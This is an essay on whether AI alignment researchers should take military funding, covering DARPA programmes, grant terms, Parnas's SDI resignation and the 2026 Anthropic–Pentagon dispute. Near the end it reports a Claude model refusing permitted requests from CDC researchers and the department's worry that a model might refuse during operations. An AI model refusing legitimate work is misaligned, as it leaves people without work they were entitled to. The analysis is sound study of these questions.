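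If militaries and companies do need alignment, a different objection applies. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, a 2020 survey for people choosing what to work on, Andrew Critch argued that industry will develop the methods it needs to release its products, with or without help from people worried about extinction. An extra researcher therefore adds less in such an area than in one that no product depends on. Critch thought that making models robust to unfamiliar conditions would contribute little to preventing extinction, and that interpretability, the study of how models produce their outputs, would contribute much more. But he expected both to be far less neglected by 2030. He was more concerned about problems involving many people and many AI systems, because a company can leave these unsolved and still sell its product.

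His argument is a problem for AE Studio. The more convincing AE Studio's claim that a military can't field AI without alignment, the more likely the military is to pay for alignment anyway, and the less one volunteer adds. The argument also weakens the critics' premise, since refusing to do well-funded work makes little difference.

DARPA has an answer, at least for AI Forge, its larger programme with two civilian agencies. According to DARPA, programme manager Matthew Marge says that some research needs both the computing power of the leading companies and the patience of universities, and is hard to do in either alone. Under its research agenda (DARPA, 2026), the programme is meant to complement commercial efforts and not duplicate them. AICRAFT also looked for ideas that other funders had passed over. Critch's point has to be applied to the individual project as well as the broad field,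 because a field can be well funded while particular approaches within it have no support.

The military's interest may also favour alignment research that makes models more capable. AE Studio argues that this kind of alignment is the most likely to last, since developers will keep it as the model improves. Pursuing it makes sense if companies would otherwise drop safety features that reduce performance. But these projects are also the hardest to tell apart from capability research, a problem Ren and colleagues warned about. A defence agency would have strong reasons to prefer them and to call them safety work.

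### Money and influence

The simplest argument for taking defence money is that there is so much of it that a small share would transform alignment research. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia cite an estimate that the potential value of the Pentagon's AI spending rose from $269 million in 2022 to $4.3 billion in 2023, when it made up 95% of the federal total.

Some people on LessWrong have argued that the Pentagon should do its own safety research because companies resent being told to spend more on safety, which leaves them less to spend on capability. Government research would take nothing from their budgets. Someone replied that safety, like software security, is hard to add afterwards, so the people who make a model safe need to work with those who make it capable. Research at a defence laboratory could come too late or never reach the companies.

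The larger problem is that hardly any of the $4.3 billion was for alignment. "Potential value" also counts money that contracts may never pay out. A researcher should compare the grants actually on offer:

| Programme | Funder | Size of award | Scale so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| AICRAFT | DARPA | $1,000 stipend and at least 60 hours of engineering | Six places |
| AI Forge | DARPA and civilian agencies | $750,000 to $3 million or more, for up to a year | 129 institutions, no active projects |
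| The Alignment Project | Governments, companies and philanthropists | Up to £1 million | Over £27 million for more than 60 projects |

*Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* gives the programme's terms. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, the page of the programme's online forum, gives the number of institutions and lists no published outcomes. The figures for the Alignment Project, a global fund launched in 2025, come from the UK AI Security Institute, one of its backers. The fund's grants average roughly £450,000.

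AI Forge could soon be the largest of these, and its awards suit expensive experiments that a civilian grant wouldn't cover. So far, though, the civilian fund has paid for much more alignment research, and a researcher with a good idea can apply there before concluding that only DARPA will pay. The civilian fund isn't free of outside interests either, since AI companies are among the businesses that stand to gain from such research.

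Supporters also hope that working with the Pentagon will influence it. In an older discussion on LessWrong, one participant wanted officials and analysts to read introductory papers on alignment and decide in advance when an AI system would be dangerous enough to regulate, as governments do with nuclear technology. National security specialists have since taken up the subject. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, covers alignment problems for officials and analysts. More than 15 chief AI officers from the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, along with eight AI companies, helped draw up the AI Forge agenda.

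This shows that officials are listening to people who work on alignment, but not that they have changed a decision because of it. Officials can also influence researchers, since those officers were telling researchers what to study. DARPA's programme managers may understand alignment well, but they don't decide which weapons the services buy or when commanders use them. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion, drawing on the strategist Thomas Schelling, argued that if powerful Americans visibly care about preventing something, rivals can threaten it to win concessions. For example, a rival might threaten an AI race to extract concessions from a government known to fear an AI catastrophe.

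In *Should Scientists and Engineers Resist Taking Military Money?*, the science writer John Horgan gives an example for each side. In 1968 a DARPA grant helped the political scientist Gene Sharp write about nonviolent action, and his books reportedly inspired movements that overthrew governments in Serbia and elsewhere. Sharp thought defence departments should pay for research into alternatives to violence. In 2005 a defence contractor paid Horgan for ideas on fighting terrorism. He offered several, including using AI to predict attacks. The contractor turned down only his suggestion to circulate Sharp's writings, which it considered "too political".

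Sharp's grant shows that defence money can pay for work with no obvious military use, but not that he influenced the Pentagon, which never funded him again. Horgan's experience is a single anecdote, but it fits the common worry that clients accept the advice that suits them and ignore the rest.

### Complicity and legitimacy

Some arguments for refusing defence money don't depend on the refusal changing the outcome. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, who work at the Mila AI institute in Montreal, apply Michael Rothberg's idea of the "implicated subject", someone who contributes to or benefits from a harmful system without directly causing the harm or controlling the system. They argue that AI researchers are implicated in AI-enabled weapons because military agencies have long funded their field and recent AI research has become an essential part of such weapons. They want researchers to recognise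 their position, without treating it as an accusation of guilt, and to act on it by refusing military money where they can and joining campaigns against military AI.

The problem with this view is that it covers too many people. An AI researcher who has never taken defence money also contributes to the field, publishes methods that militaries can read, and benefits from the high salaries that demand for AI brings. Implication alone is therefore no reason for a researcher to choose a civilian grant over AICRAFT. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia also need to claim that military money brings universities and armed forces closer together and makes the relationship seem normal. They support this claim about consequences with history and studies of grant programmes, but they don't compare researchers who took the money with others who didn't.

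Alignment research can also reach the military without DARPA. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026), a joint project of AE Studio and Anthropic, describes GRAM, a way to train a language model with dangerous knowledge in separate modules. A developer can switch a module off for the public and on for trusted users. This could keep knowledge about biological weapons from terrorists, and it could also let one model serve both the public and an army, with extra modules switched on for the army. AE Studio lists GRAM as "awardable" on a marketplace run by the Pentagon's AI office, which means the office considers it suitable to buy but doesn't show that anyone has bought it.

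The link between alignment research and killing also depends on the weapon. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, an insider's account of an AI company's defence contract, argues that a large general-purpose model is an extremely poor fit for steering a weapon. Autonomous drones are useful mainly because they work when an enemy jams their radio link, so they need a small model on board rather than a large one in a data centre. If that is right, research on large language models contributes little to these drones. It could still contribute to choosing targets, which happens in offices with good network connections.

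Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia suggest that researchers who can't avoid military money, such as students who depend on a supervisor's grant, examine how their work serves military agendas and look for collective ways to "sabotage" those agendas. Sabotage could be dangerous in assurance research, because deliberately weakening a test might help put a faulty weapon into service and harm people near its targets.

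A separate concern is that respected alignment researchers who work with the Pentagon may make its systems look safer than they are. Their participation could add credibility to the loose safety language that Khlaaf and Myers West criticise. This gives a researcher a reason to refuse even if the sprint would produce nothing useful to a weapon, because an official could still cite the collaboration.

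But a department that lists testing among its "blockers" doesn't seem to feel much need for such approval, and two weeks of part-time advice would give it little credibility. Outside researchers can also damage a system's reputation by reporting faults. The concern is more serious for large, well-publicised partnerships, or if researchers let officials describe a small experiment as proof that a model is safe.

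Researchers can also send a public message by refusing. NDTV Profit reported in 2026 (*Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models*) that the AI safety researcher Alex Turner had resigned from Google DeepMind after raising concerns about its defence agreements. He said that Google had broken its ethical promises because its terms for the Pentagon did not firmly rule out mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. His complaint was about the terms, so it is unclear whether he would accept defence money for alignment research under better ones.

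### The research agenda and the race

Defence money may also change what alignment researchers study. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia cite the historian Yarden Katz, who argues that military patrons shaped AI from the 1960s, including the field's idea that intelligence means solving abstract puzzles. That idea suited tasks such as recognising objects in surveillance pictures. If Katz is right, the money affected the field's basic assumptions as well as its choice of projects.

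AE Studio's own programmes show signs of a narrower agenda. AICRAFT accepted any approach to alignment, whereas applicants to its successor have to address one of six open questions. The change may only reflect what AE Studio learned from the first round, and the questions could be excellent ones. Critics should look at whether the questions concern alignment in general or the needs of a military user. DARPA is more explicit about AI Forge, which it says will focus on research "unique to national security needs". According to DARPA's *AI Forge*, the programme's hypothesis is that such research can speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies. A project on how to keep a powerful model from deceiving its developers might have to be rewritten as one about reliability in combat.

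People sometimes wrongly label a funding call as relevant to alignment. *Important news for AI alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, drew attention to a call from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. A commenter replied that the call sounded like capabilities research and that the post never explained its connection to alignment. A researcher short of money might apply anyway and describe their project to fit the call.

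Every funder affects the agenda, however, including the AI companies, which produce around a quarter of the papers at AI conferences. AI Forge's three subjects, interpretability, control and robustness against attack, are also central to civilian alignment research. Defence work can also be useful for other purposes. The British government research agency ARIA (2025) cites HACMS, DARPA's programme of mathematically proven software, as a precedent for its own plan to protect power grids and water systems from AI-assisted hackers. It also hired Kathleen Fisher, who had led HACMS, as its chief executive. So the agenda may shift without harming civilian safety, provided the results are public and address problems that civilians also have.

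The worry about race pressure is that researchers who want defence money have to present alignment as a way to beat a rival. AE Studio tells officials that the nation which fields aligned AI "gets AI it can trust with the mission", and it promotes a Wall Street Journal article called *How to Beat China and Make AI Safe*. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk hosted by the safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker warned of AI that could design biological weapons in minutes, but also said that Beijing wants AI dominance as the basis for an international order built on control. An official who believes the claim about Beijing may fund alignment and also speed up the rest of AI development. The models of rivalry between states suggest that a partial safety gain can then leave both sides worse off.

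Supporters can reply that they did not start the race. CNAS says that China's army is looking to use language models throughout its command and intelligence systems, and American officials do not need alignment researchers to tell them so. Published alignment methods are also available to both countries, so they could make accidents less likely on each side. This seems right as a defence of the research, but it is a weaker defence of promoting alignment as a way to win, because researchers can explain why alignment matters without promising victory. More than 1,100 researchers at leading AI companies have taken the opposite approach and signed a petition asking the US government to help slow AI development, according to NDTV Profit.

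### David Parnas's resignation

In 1985 David Parnas, a leading software engineer, refused defence money because he thought nobody could make President Reagan's proposed shield against nuclear missiles trustworthy. The managers of the shield programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, had put him on a panel that paid $1,000 a day for advice on the computing it would need. He resigned within weeks and sent them a set of essays, which he published that year as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*.

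Parnas was not against defence work. He had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft and said that his conclusions didn't rest on politics. His case was about assurance:

1. Programmers would have to write the software without knowing what the enemy's missiles and decoys would look like.
2. Nobody could test it realistically, since that would take a full-scale nuclear attack.
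3. All large programs contain errors, and engineers normally find many of them only in use. An attack would be over too quickly for anybody to correct them.
4. Mathematical proof wouldn't solve the problem, because a proof needs a precise specification and nobody could write one.
5. AI wouldn't solve it either. The AI programs of the time relied on rules of thumb that their authors added by trial and error, which made the programs' behaviour hard to predict.

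He concluded that the United States could never have justified confidence in the shield, even if it happened to work, and would therefore keep its nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union couldn't be sure the shield would fail, so it would build more missiles, feeding the arms race without protecting anybody.

In *SDI: A Violation of Professional Responsibility* (1987), Parnas wrote that few of the researchers he spoke to who took the programme's money disputed his technical conclusions. Some told him that the government would spend the money anyway, so they might as well use it for good computer science. He thought this misled the public about what the money could achieve, and he had argued in one of his 1985 essays that the programme was an inefficient way to fund worthwhile research.

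His resignation did not stop the programme. The remaining panel members reported that the software was feasible if designers divided the shield into loosely connected parts, and the government went on spending billions of dollars. Several thousand other scientists pledged not to take the money, but others still did the research. In 1988, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment warned of a significant chance that the software would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in war. The Clinton administration ended the programme in its original form in 1993, before any shield was built. This was probably due more to the end of the Cold War, the cost and the difficulty of building the weapons than to anything Parnas wrote, but he had given sceptics in Congress and the press an argument they could check.

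Parnas's example is a stronger precedent for some refusals than for others. A drone's target recogniser is easier to assure than a missile shield, because testers can fly it over real vehicles and crews can report some of its mistakes. His reasoning would apply better to an AI that had to manage the first hours of a war between major powers, which nobody can rehearse. It hardly applies to AICRAFT, which asked for ideas for making AI trustworthy without assuming that anyone already could.

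Parnas's example suggests that refusing publicly could change more than withdrawing an application. If a researcher quietly doesn't apply for a sprint, AE Studio picks somebody else and the Pentagon learns nothing. Parnas joined the Strategic Defense Initiative's computing panel, looked at the problem and told the public why he thought nobody could solve it. A researcher who found a similar flaw in a military AI system could do the same, but only if the contract allowed publication and the flaw wasn't secret.

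## Which funding terms researchers accept, and whether they matter

Grant terms largely determine whether a researcher could go public as Parnas did. They also affect who accepts the money, although AI professionals seem to care more about how the military will use their work.

### What AI professionals said in 2020

*“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports the most detailed survey on this subject, conducted for CSET, the Georgetown University research centre, from March to May 2020. The researchers emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at American companies, and 160 responded, a rate of 4%. Of those, 38% felt positive about working on an AI project with Pentagon funding, nearly 40% were neutral and less than a quarter felt negative, including 7% who felt extremely negative.

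Aiken and colleagues also gave each person one of five imaginary contracts and asked how willing they would be to work on it. Two humanitarian contracts were for predicting extreme weather, two battlefield contracts were for augmented-reality headsets to make soldiers more effective, and one back-office contract was for the Pentagon's own administration.

| Imaginary contract | People asked | Willing to work on it |
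|---|---|---|
| Disaster relief in the US | 21 | 86% |
| Disaster relief with allies | 26 | 81% |
| Headsets for US combat | 19 | 42% |
| Headsets for combat with allies, or back-office work | 52 | About 55% for the two groups together |

The last figure follows from the overall result that 64% were willing. Average willingness was 0.9 points lower for battlefield projects than for humanitarian ones, and 0.6 points lower for back-office work. It is a little surprising that office software did so much worse than disaster relief. Respondents may have wanted their work to do some obvious good as well as avoid harm.

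The groups were tiny, and the 42% is eight people out of 19, which is consistent with a true figure anywhere from about 23% to 64%. The answers concerned a headset, not a weapon, so they are weak evidence of who would work on a target recogniser. Removing the words "defense" and "security" from the invitation made no clear difference to how many people replied, so the topic may not have put many off. Those who replied could still have had unusual views. Everyone in the sample worked in industry, which leaves out the university researchers who apply for many basic-research grants.

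When asked what would make them more willing, more than half of the 133 people who answered chose funding for basic research only. Just over 40% chose defensive applications, and similar numbers chose stronger commitments on safety or privacy. Fewer chose looser restrictions on publication. When people gave their own reasons for refusing, 59% mentioned doing harm, and the next most common reason was constraints such as limits on publishing.

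But a large majority of those asked were not at all familiar with the Pentagon's budget categories. They liked the idea of basic research without knowing what rules come with it. Only 17% said they always knew who was paying for their projects.

### Newer evidence

The survey predates the disputes of 2026, when the Pentagon barred the AI company Anthropic from its work after the company asked for limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. No survey of AI professionals appears to have covered the subject since then. The closest is a 2021 survey of software engineers by the think tank RAND, which CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* compares with the 2020 one. RAND had 1,178 responses, but these were only 1.1% of the people it contacted. Most of its respondents were comfortable with a wide range of military uses of AI, while 71% were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force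 unsupervised. (The comparison gives CSET's own survey 164 responses and a 1.4% response rate, which doesn't match the original report.)

Two 2026 polls surveyed other groups, so they cannot show what researchers would accept. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* covers 1,976 American adults, and IST's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* covers people who work in or around government.

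In April 2026 more than 600 Google employees, many at Google DeepMind, asked the company to refuse all classified work for the Pentagon, according to News India Times' *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon*. They argued that otherwise they could not learn of harmful uses or stop them. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reported that the research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned over the company's existing military contracts. People who sign petitions or resign are not a representative sample of their profession, so the share who would work on a battlefield project today could be well above or below 42%.

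### Basic research and the later stages

The Pentagon sorts its research and development budget into eight categories. Category 6.1 is for basic research, 6.2 for applied research and 6.3 for advanced technology development, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Research, Development, Test, and Evaluation (RDT&E)*. Later categories cover prototypes and finished systems.

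The categories 6.1, 6.2 and 6.3 describe how far the work has got, and the same idea may pass through all three. For example, a 6.1 project might study why neural networks are so confident about images unlike any in their training data. A 6.2 project could use the findings to make a drone's recogniser flag unfamiliar vehicles. A 6.3 project could install that recogniser in an experimental drone and fly it over a test range.

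Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) report in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* that basic research (6.1) and applied research (6.2) together made up less than 10% of the Pentagon's research and development spending in 2022, and that basic research received about a third as much as applied research. That puts basic research below 2.5% of the total.

### Is a 6.1 grant like a civilian one?

AE Studio relied on this category when it compared AICRAFT to projects that the National Science Foundation funds. The comparison has considerable merit, because the Pentagon defines basic research as work done without a specific application or product in mind, and universities normally publish the results. Militaries can read published methods regardless of who funded them, so choosing a civilian grant doesn't stop them from using the method in a drone.

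The "no specific application" part of the argument is weaker than it sounds, because Congress has expected defence research to serve defence. In 1969 Mike Mansfield, the Senate majority leader, complained that the Pentagon had spent $400 million in a year on research unrelated to its mission. Officials replied that much of it met current or potential military needs. Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the department's research money for fiscal year 1970 to projects with a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation" (quoted in GAO, *Implementation Of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, 1970).

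The amendment changed less than its wording suggests. The Air Force found that the projects it might have to question were worth far less than the budget cuts it already faced, so it used the rule mainly to decide what to cut. The following year, Congress loosened the rule to require only a potential relationship to a military function. Science for the People's *Resurgent Militarism in Academia*, written by opponents of military research, does credit the amendment with moving some military work out of universities for a time.

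Mansfield's strict rule made it hard to claim that a Pentagon grant was just like a civilian one. The looser version brought back the ambiguity, because an official can approve a grant with several weapons in mind even when the mathematician doing the work isn't thinking of any.

Widder and colleagues found plenty of this ambiguity in the Pentagon's calls for proposals. They collected 7,187 documents from 2007 to 2023, used search and clustering software to find relevant ones, and read a selection closely. In a 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, the Pentagon asks for "blue sky" research and quotes the definition of basic research, but also requires the work to relate to long-term national security needs and mentions training students for the defence workforce. In a call aimed at historically Black colleges, the Army suggests that research on laser sensing could help with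 artillery targeting.

These calls are good evidence of what the Pentagon wants but weaker evidence of what researchers do with the money, because Widder and colleagues did not follow the resulting grants and describe their reading as indicative. A scientist may add a sentence about national security and then carry out the same project they would have proposed to a civilian agency. Civilian funders also choose topics, and the law that set up the National Science Foundation lists national defence among its purposes. Military and civilian funders differ in degree, and the difference is probably greater for a whole field than for one project, because a funder that pays for most of a field decides which questions hundreds of people work on.

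Military and civilian grants differ more in how they lead to further funding. One basic-research call, for the "Internet of Battlefield Things", offers an "Enhanced Program" that funds follow-on applied research. A team that does well in the first stage will already know the programme manager and the military problem, and will have staff whose salaries end with the grant. The team can decline the follow-on, but a laboratory leader with students to support may find it hard to do so. A civilian grant can also lead to military work, though it is less likely to come with an offer of follow-on military funding.

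### The 1985 promise of openness

The other half of the argument, open publication, has firmer support. The White House issued its *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually called NSDD-189, the year Parnas resigned. Officials worried that the Soviet bloc was acquiring American technology, but a National Academy of Sciences study had concluded that universities and open scientific communication were only a minor source of these leaks.

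President Reagan's directive made it policy to leave the results of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires secrecy, the agency has to classify the work. It must consider whether to do so before awarding a grant, and review the project periodically afterwards. Unless the work is classified, nobody may restrict how researchers carry it out or report it, except as the law provides.

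*Physics Today* welcomed the directive in its editorial *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* (1985), but added that the real test would be how it worked in practice. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* warned of a loophole in the directive and its covering memorandum. The exception for existing law is fairly wide, because export-control laws can restrict unclassified technical information.

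The directive counts both basic and applied research as fundamental if scientists would ordinarily publish the results. A 6.2 grant can therefore be as open as a 6.1 grant, and researchers can't tell from the budget category whether they will be free to publish. The directive protects only the flow of information. It doesn't help the 2020 respondents who worried about harmful uses, because no grant can both allow open publication and control what armies do with the findings.

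Universities also set their own rules. Carnegie Mellon, which gets 42% of its research funding from the Pentagon according to Widder and colleagues, requires by default that researchers be free to publish. It allows restricted work in some semi-independent units, and by exception in academic departments. Its computer science school has also distinguished weapons research from other military research, but it classed an autonomous tactical vehicle called Crusher as non-weapons research because the university had not mounted weapons on it. Researchers who rely on a university's distinction like this should check what each category covers.

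### Two grants that differ only in their terms

Two hypothetical 6.1 grants from the same agency fund the same project, with the same people and methods. Each pays a university team $600,000 over two years to study how image recognisers fail on unfamiliar vehicles.

| Term | Open grant | Closed grant |
|---|---|---|
| Right to publish | The agency has 30 days to comment, but no veto | The agency must approve every paper |
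| Code and data | The university owns and releases them | The agency owns them and can withhold them |
| Who judges proposals and renewals | Outside scientists, on scientific merit | A programme manager, on military relevance |
| Classification | The agency has reviewed the plan and found nothing to classify; the team may leave if that changes | The agency can move the project into a classified programme and keep the team's work |
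| Negative results | The team must publish them | The team reports them only to the agency |

After 14 months, the team discovers that a popular method for flagging unfamiliar objects misses half the farm machines in its test. Under the open grant, the team publishes the finding, so companies that make driverless tractors learn of the problem, as do hospitals that use a similar method to flag unusual scans. Under the closed grant, perhaps only the agency finds out. The agency can use the finding to improve its drone either way, so the closed terms remove most of the civilian benefit without reducing the military benefit.

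Openness also carries risks. An enemy who reads the paper may disguise a missile launcher as a combine harvester. The agency could reasonably delay publication of the exact images that fool a system already in service, as long as the team could publish its method and the overall failure rate. Rival armies could also use the paper to improve their own recognisers. Critics who object to any added military capability might even consider the open grant worse, because it helps more than one army.

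Ownership determines whether anyone else can check the result. If the agency keeps the 2,000 test images, other teams can't repeat the test. But owning the code doesn't let the university keep it from the military, because the government normally gets a free licence to use inventions that universities make with federal money, including money from civilian agencies.

The choice of judges can change the research even if nothing is forbidden. The programme manager on the closed grant may care more about missed tanks than about tractors marked as tanks, since a missed tank threatens friendly troops. A team that wants its grant renewed will notice this, and by the second year it may be spending most of its time on armoured vehicles, so the project will do less for the farmer near the target. Outside scientists have their own biases, such as a taste for fashionable methods, but those have less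 to do with whose lives the recogniser protects.

Classification can override all the other terms, which helps explain why the Google employees' main demand concerned it. Their worry was that secrecy hides how a customer uses a company's product. For a research team, secrecy also hides the team's own findings, and it can cut foreign students off from their project halfway through. In the 2020 survey, respondents with a positive view of Pentagon projects often named clearance requirements as a drawback, while only one of the 17 with a negative view did.

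The right to report negative results matters most in assurance research, because an assurance case depends on knowing about the failures. Suppose a recogniser wrongly marks 1 in 100 civilian vehicles as armoured, and ten teams each test it on 100 vehicles. Each team has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of seeing no false marks, so roughly four teams will see none. If the agency releases only those four results, readers see 400 trials without an error and conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 0.75%, when it is actually 1%. With 20 teams, about seven would see no false marks and readers would put the rate below 0.43%, so funding more research would make the published evidence more misleading.

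Even with the right to publish failures, researchers who hope for a follow-on contract have a motive to understate or withhold them. The open grant addresses this by requiring publication. The agency could also require the team to publish its test plan before starting, so that readers could notice a missing result.

Asking for better terms may achieve more than refusing the money, especially if a whole university asks. If a university refuses publication limits for all its staff, as Carnegie Mellon does by default, the agency has to change the grant or find another university. A team that can win only one change should probably ask for the right to publish its results, including failures, without approval. It should also get the agency's decision on classification in writing before it signs, and ask what happens to its data if that decision changes.

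## How AI companies and safety organisations have dealt with the Pentagon

AI companies also negotiate terms with the Pentagon, but their terms cover how the department may use a finished product. In 2026 the department cut off Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, over two such terms. Anthropic insisted on them partly because it considered its models not reliable enough, so the dispute also bears on whether a lack of assurance holds back military AI.

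The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts both sides accept. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

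That autumn, the department wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Hegseth's January 2026 strategy made a similar clause compulsory in the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see what the department asked Claude to do.

### Two reasons for refusing

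Anthropic's chief executive explained the refusal on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for keeping Claude out of fully autonomous weapons. He wrote that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power such weapons, so supplying AI for them would put American troops and civilians at risk. He also wrote that, without proper oversight, these weapons can't be relied on to show the critical judgement of trained soldiers, and that the guardrails they need "don't exist today".

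Neither reason is an objection to autonomous weapons as such. Amodei called partly autonomous weapons vital to defending democracy and wrote that fully autonomous ones may prove critical too.

He objected to mass surveillance for a different reason, arguing that powerful AI can combine scattered records, many of which the government can already buy without a warrant, into a picture of anyone's life. Better models would make that problem worse, so Anthropic could one day accept autonomous weapons and still refuse mass surveillance.

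Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on research to make its systems more reliable, but the department had not accepted. The offer resembles AE Studio's case for working with DARPA, which is that military users need reliability and researchers can help provide it. Critics of assurance research worry about this kind of offer, in which a company known for its safety work proposes to help make AI reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

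This is a clear case of poor reliability keeping AI out of a weapon, but the decision was the supplier's rather than the military's. Research that made Claude reliable would have removed an obstacle that Anthropic itself had created. That obstacle may have been small, since Amodei wrote that, as far as Anthropic knew, the two exceptions had not slowed the armed forces' adoption of its models, and the department said it did not want to build weapons that operate without human involvement.

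The department didn't take up the offer, which is some evidence against the critics' first premise, because an organisation that was waiting for reliable models should have been interested. But accepting might have looked like conceding that Anthropic was right about the risk, or the department could have preferred to do the research with another company. Amodei's statement doesn't say what the research would have involved or who would have paid for it, so the department may also have thought it a poor offer.

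### If the models became reliable

If a successor to Claude controlled a strike drone, and realistic tests showed that it hit the wrong target less often than trained crews do, Amodei's first reason would no longer apply. He gave no error rate that Anthropic would accept, so it is unclear how good the results would have to be. Khlaaf and Myers West criticise AI companies for omitting this kind of threshold.

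The second reason could still apply to more reliable models, depending on what Amodei meant by judgement. If he meant the ability to tell a farmer from a fighter in a confusing scene, that is another form of reliability, and better models would eventually provide it. If he meant a soldier's ability to refuse an unlawful order, a more reliable drone could make the problem worse by carrying out the order, like the obedient system that fires on an ambulance.

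His other writing suggests that he had the second meaning at least partly in mind. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he published an essay in January that called for a hard line against AI abuses within democracies and warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism". A government that wants to use weapons against its own citizens currently needs willing soldiers, and reliable autonomous weapons would reduce that need.

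The missing oversight would have to come from rules and institutions, because research on the model can't supply it. Examples include a limit on how many armed drones one person may command, a full strike log that the commander can't alter, or an official outside the chain of command who can stop an operation. Assurance methods could help by showing that the log is complete or that the stop command works.

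If both conditions were met, the statement would give Anthropic no reason to keep refusing. For someone like Rorvig, who objects to adding to a military's power at all, the refusal is therefore only a delay. Someone who mainly fears accidents or abuse might think the conditions are about right, but would want to know who decides when the department has met them, which under the contract would have been Anthropic.

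### The department's case

The department held that a supplier shouldn't decide how the armed forces use its product. Announcing the break on 27 February, Hegseth wrote that the department must have "full, unrestricted access" to Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose, and accused the company of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. About an hour earlier, President Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

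The department said it wasn't asking to do either of the things Anthropic had ruled out. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the department wanted neither that nor AI weapons that operate without human involvement. Anthropic could reply that a customer loses little by promising not to do something it doesn't want to do. The department could answer that it would then have to agree to similar limits with every supplier, each with its own definition of autonomy or surveillance, and that its needs might change in a future war.

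Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, made a more practical argument in a four-page memo of 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also claimed the company wanted a role in approving operational decisions. In a later court declaration, he traced this to a December 2025 meeting where, he said, Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits.

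A commander would have good reason to object to such a phone call, since people could die while the company decided. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that generally supports Trump, argues more broadly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it provides a mission-critical system and keeps control over lawful uses of it.

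These arguments are also about reliability, but they concern a different failure. Anthropic worried that Claude would attack the wrong target, while the department worried that Claude or Anthropic would refuse to attack the right one. The tests of refusal in chatbots suggest that reducing one kind of failure can increase the other.

By November, Michael was describing the limits more broadly. *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Freedom Bunker's repost of an article on his CNBC interview, quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms forbid using its software for battlefield management and weapons development. That is hard to reconcile with the court's account, in which only two restrictions were still in dispute, or with Amodei's list of Claude's existing work for the department, which included operational planning.

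### The supply-chain-risk designation

The Pentagon could have bought from another supplier if it disliked Anthropic's terms, and Amodei offered to help with the move. But on 24 February Hegseth had told Anthropic that he would declare it a supply-chain risk unless it gave way within three days. That label is meant for companies that might let an enemy tamper with military systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

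Hegseth formally made the designation on 3 March, under two laws. His earlier announcement had also barred every military contractor from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results on much the same facts.

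| | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | Court of appeals in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A military procurement statute of 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the law require bad intent? | Yes | No |
| Why the department acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
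| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, two votes to one |

The difference in wording explains part of the conflict. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* notes that the appeals court distinguished the California ruling instead of rejecting it. The dissenting judge thought the 2018 law required malicious intent as well, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Statutory wording does less to explain why the courts disagreed about the department's motive.

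The two courts also interpreted two incidents differently. In the first, a version of Claude refused some requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The appeals court counted this as evidence that the model might refuse to work during a military operation. The California court noted that the researchers had been using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem. In the second, according to Michael, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in an operation. The appeals court treated this as a sign of risk too, but the California court found it undisputed that Amodei had told the department he had no objection.

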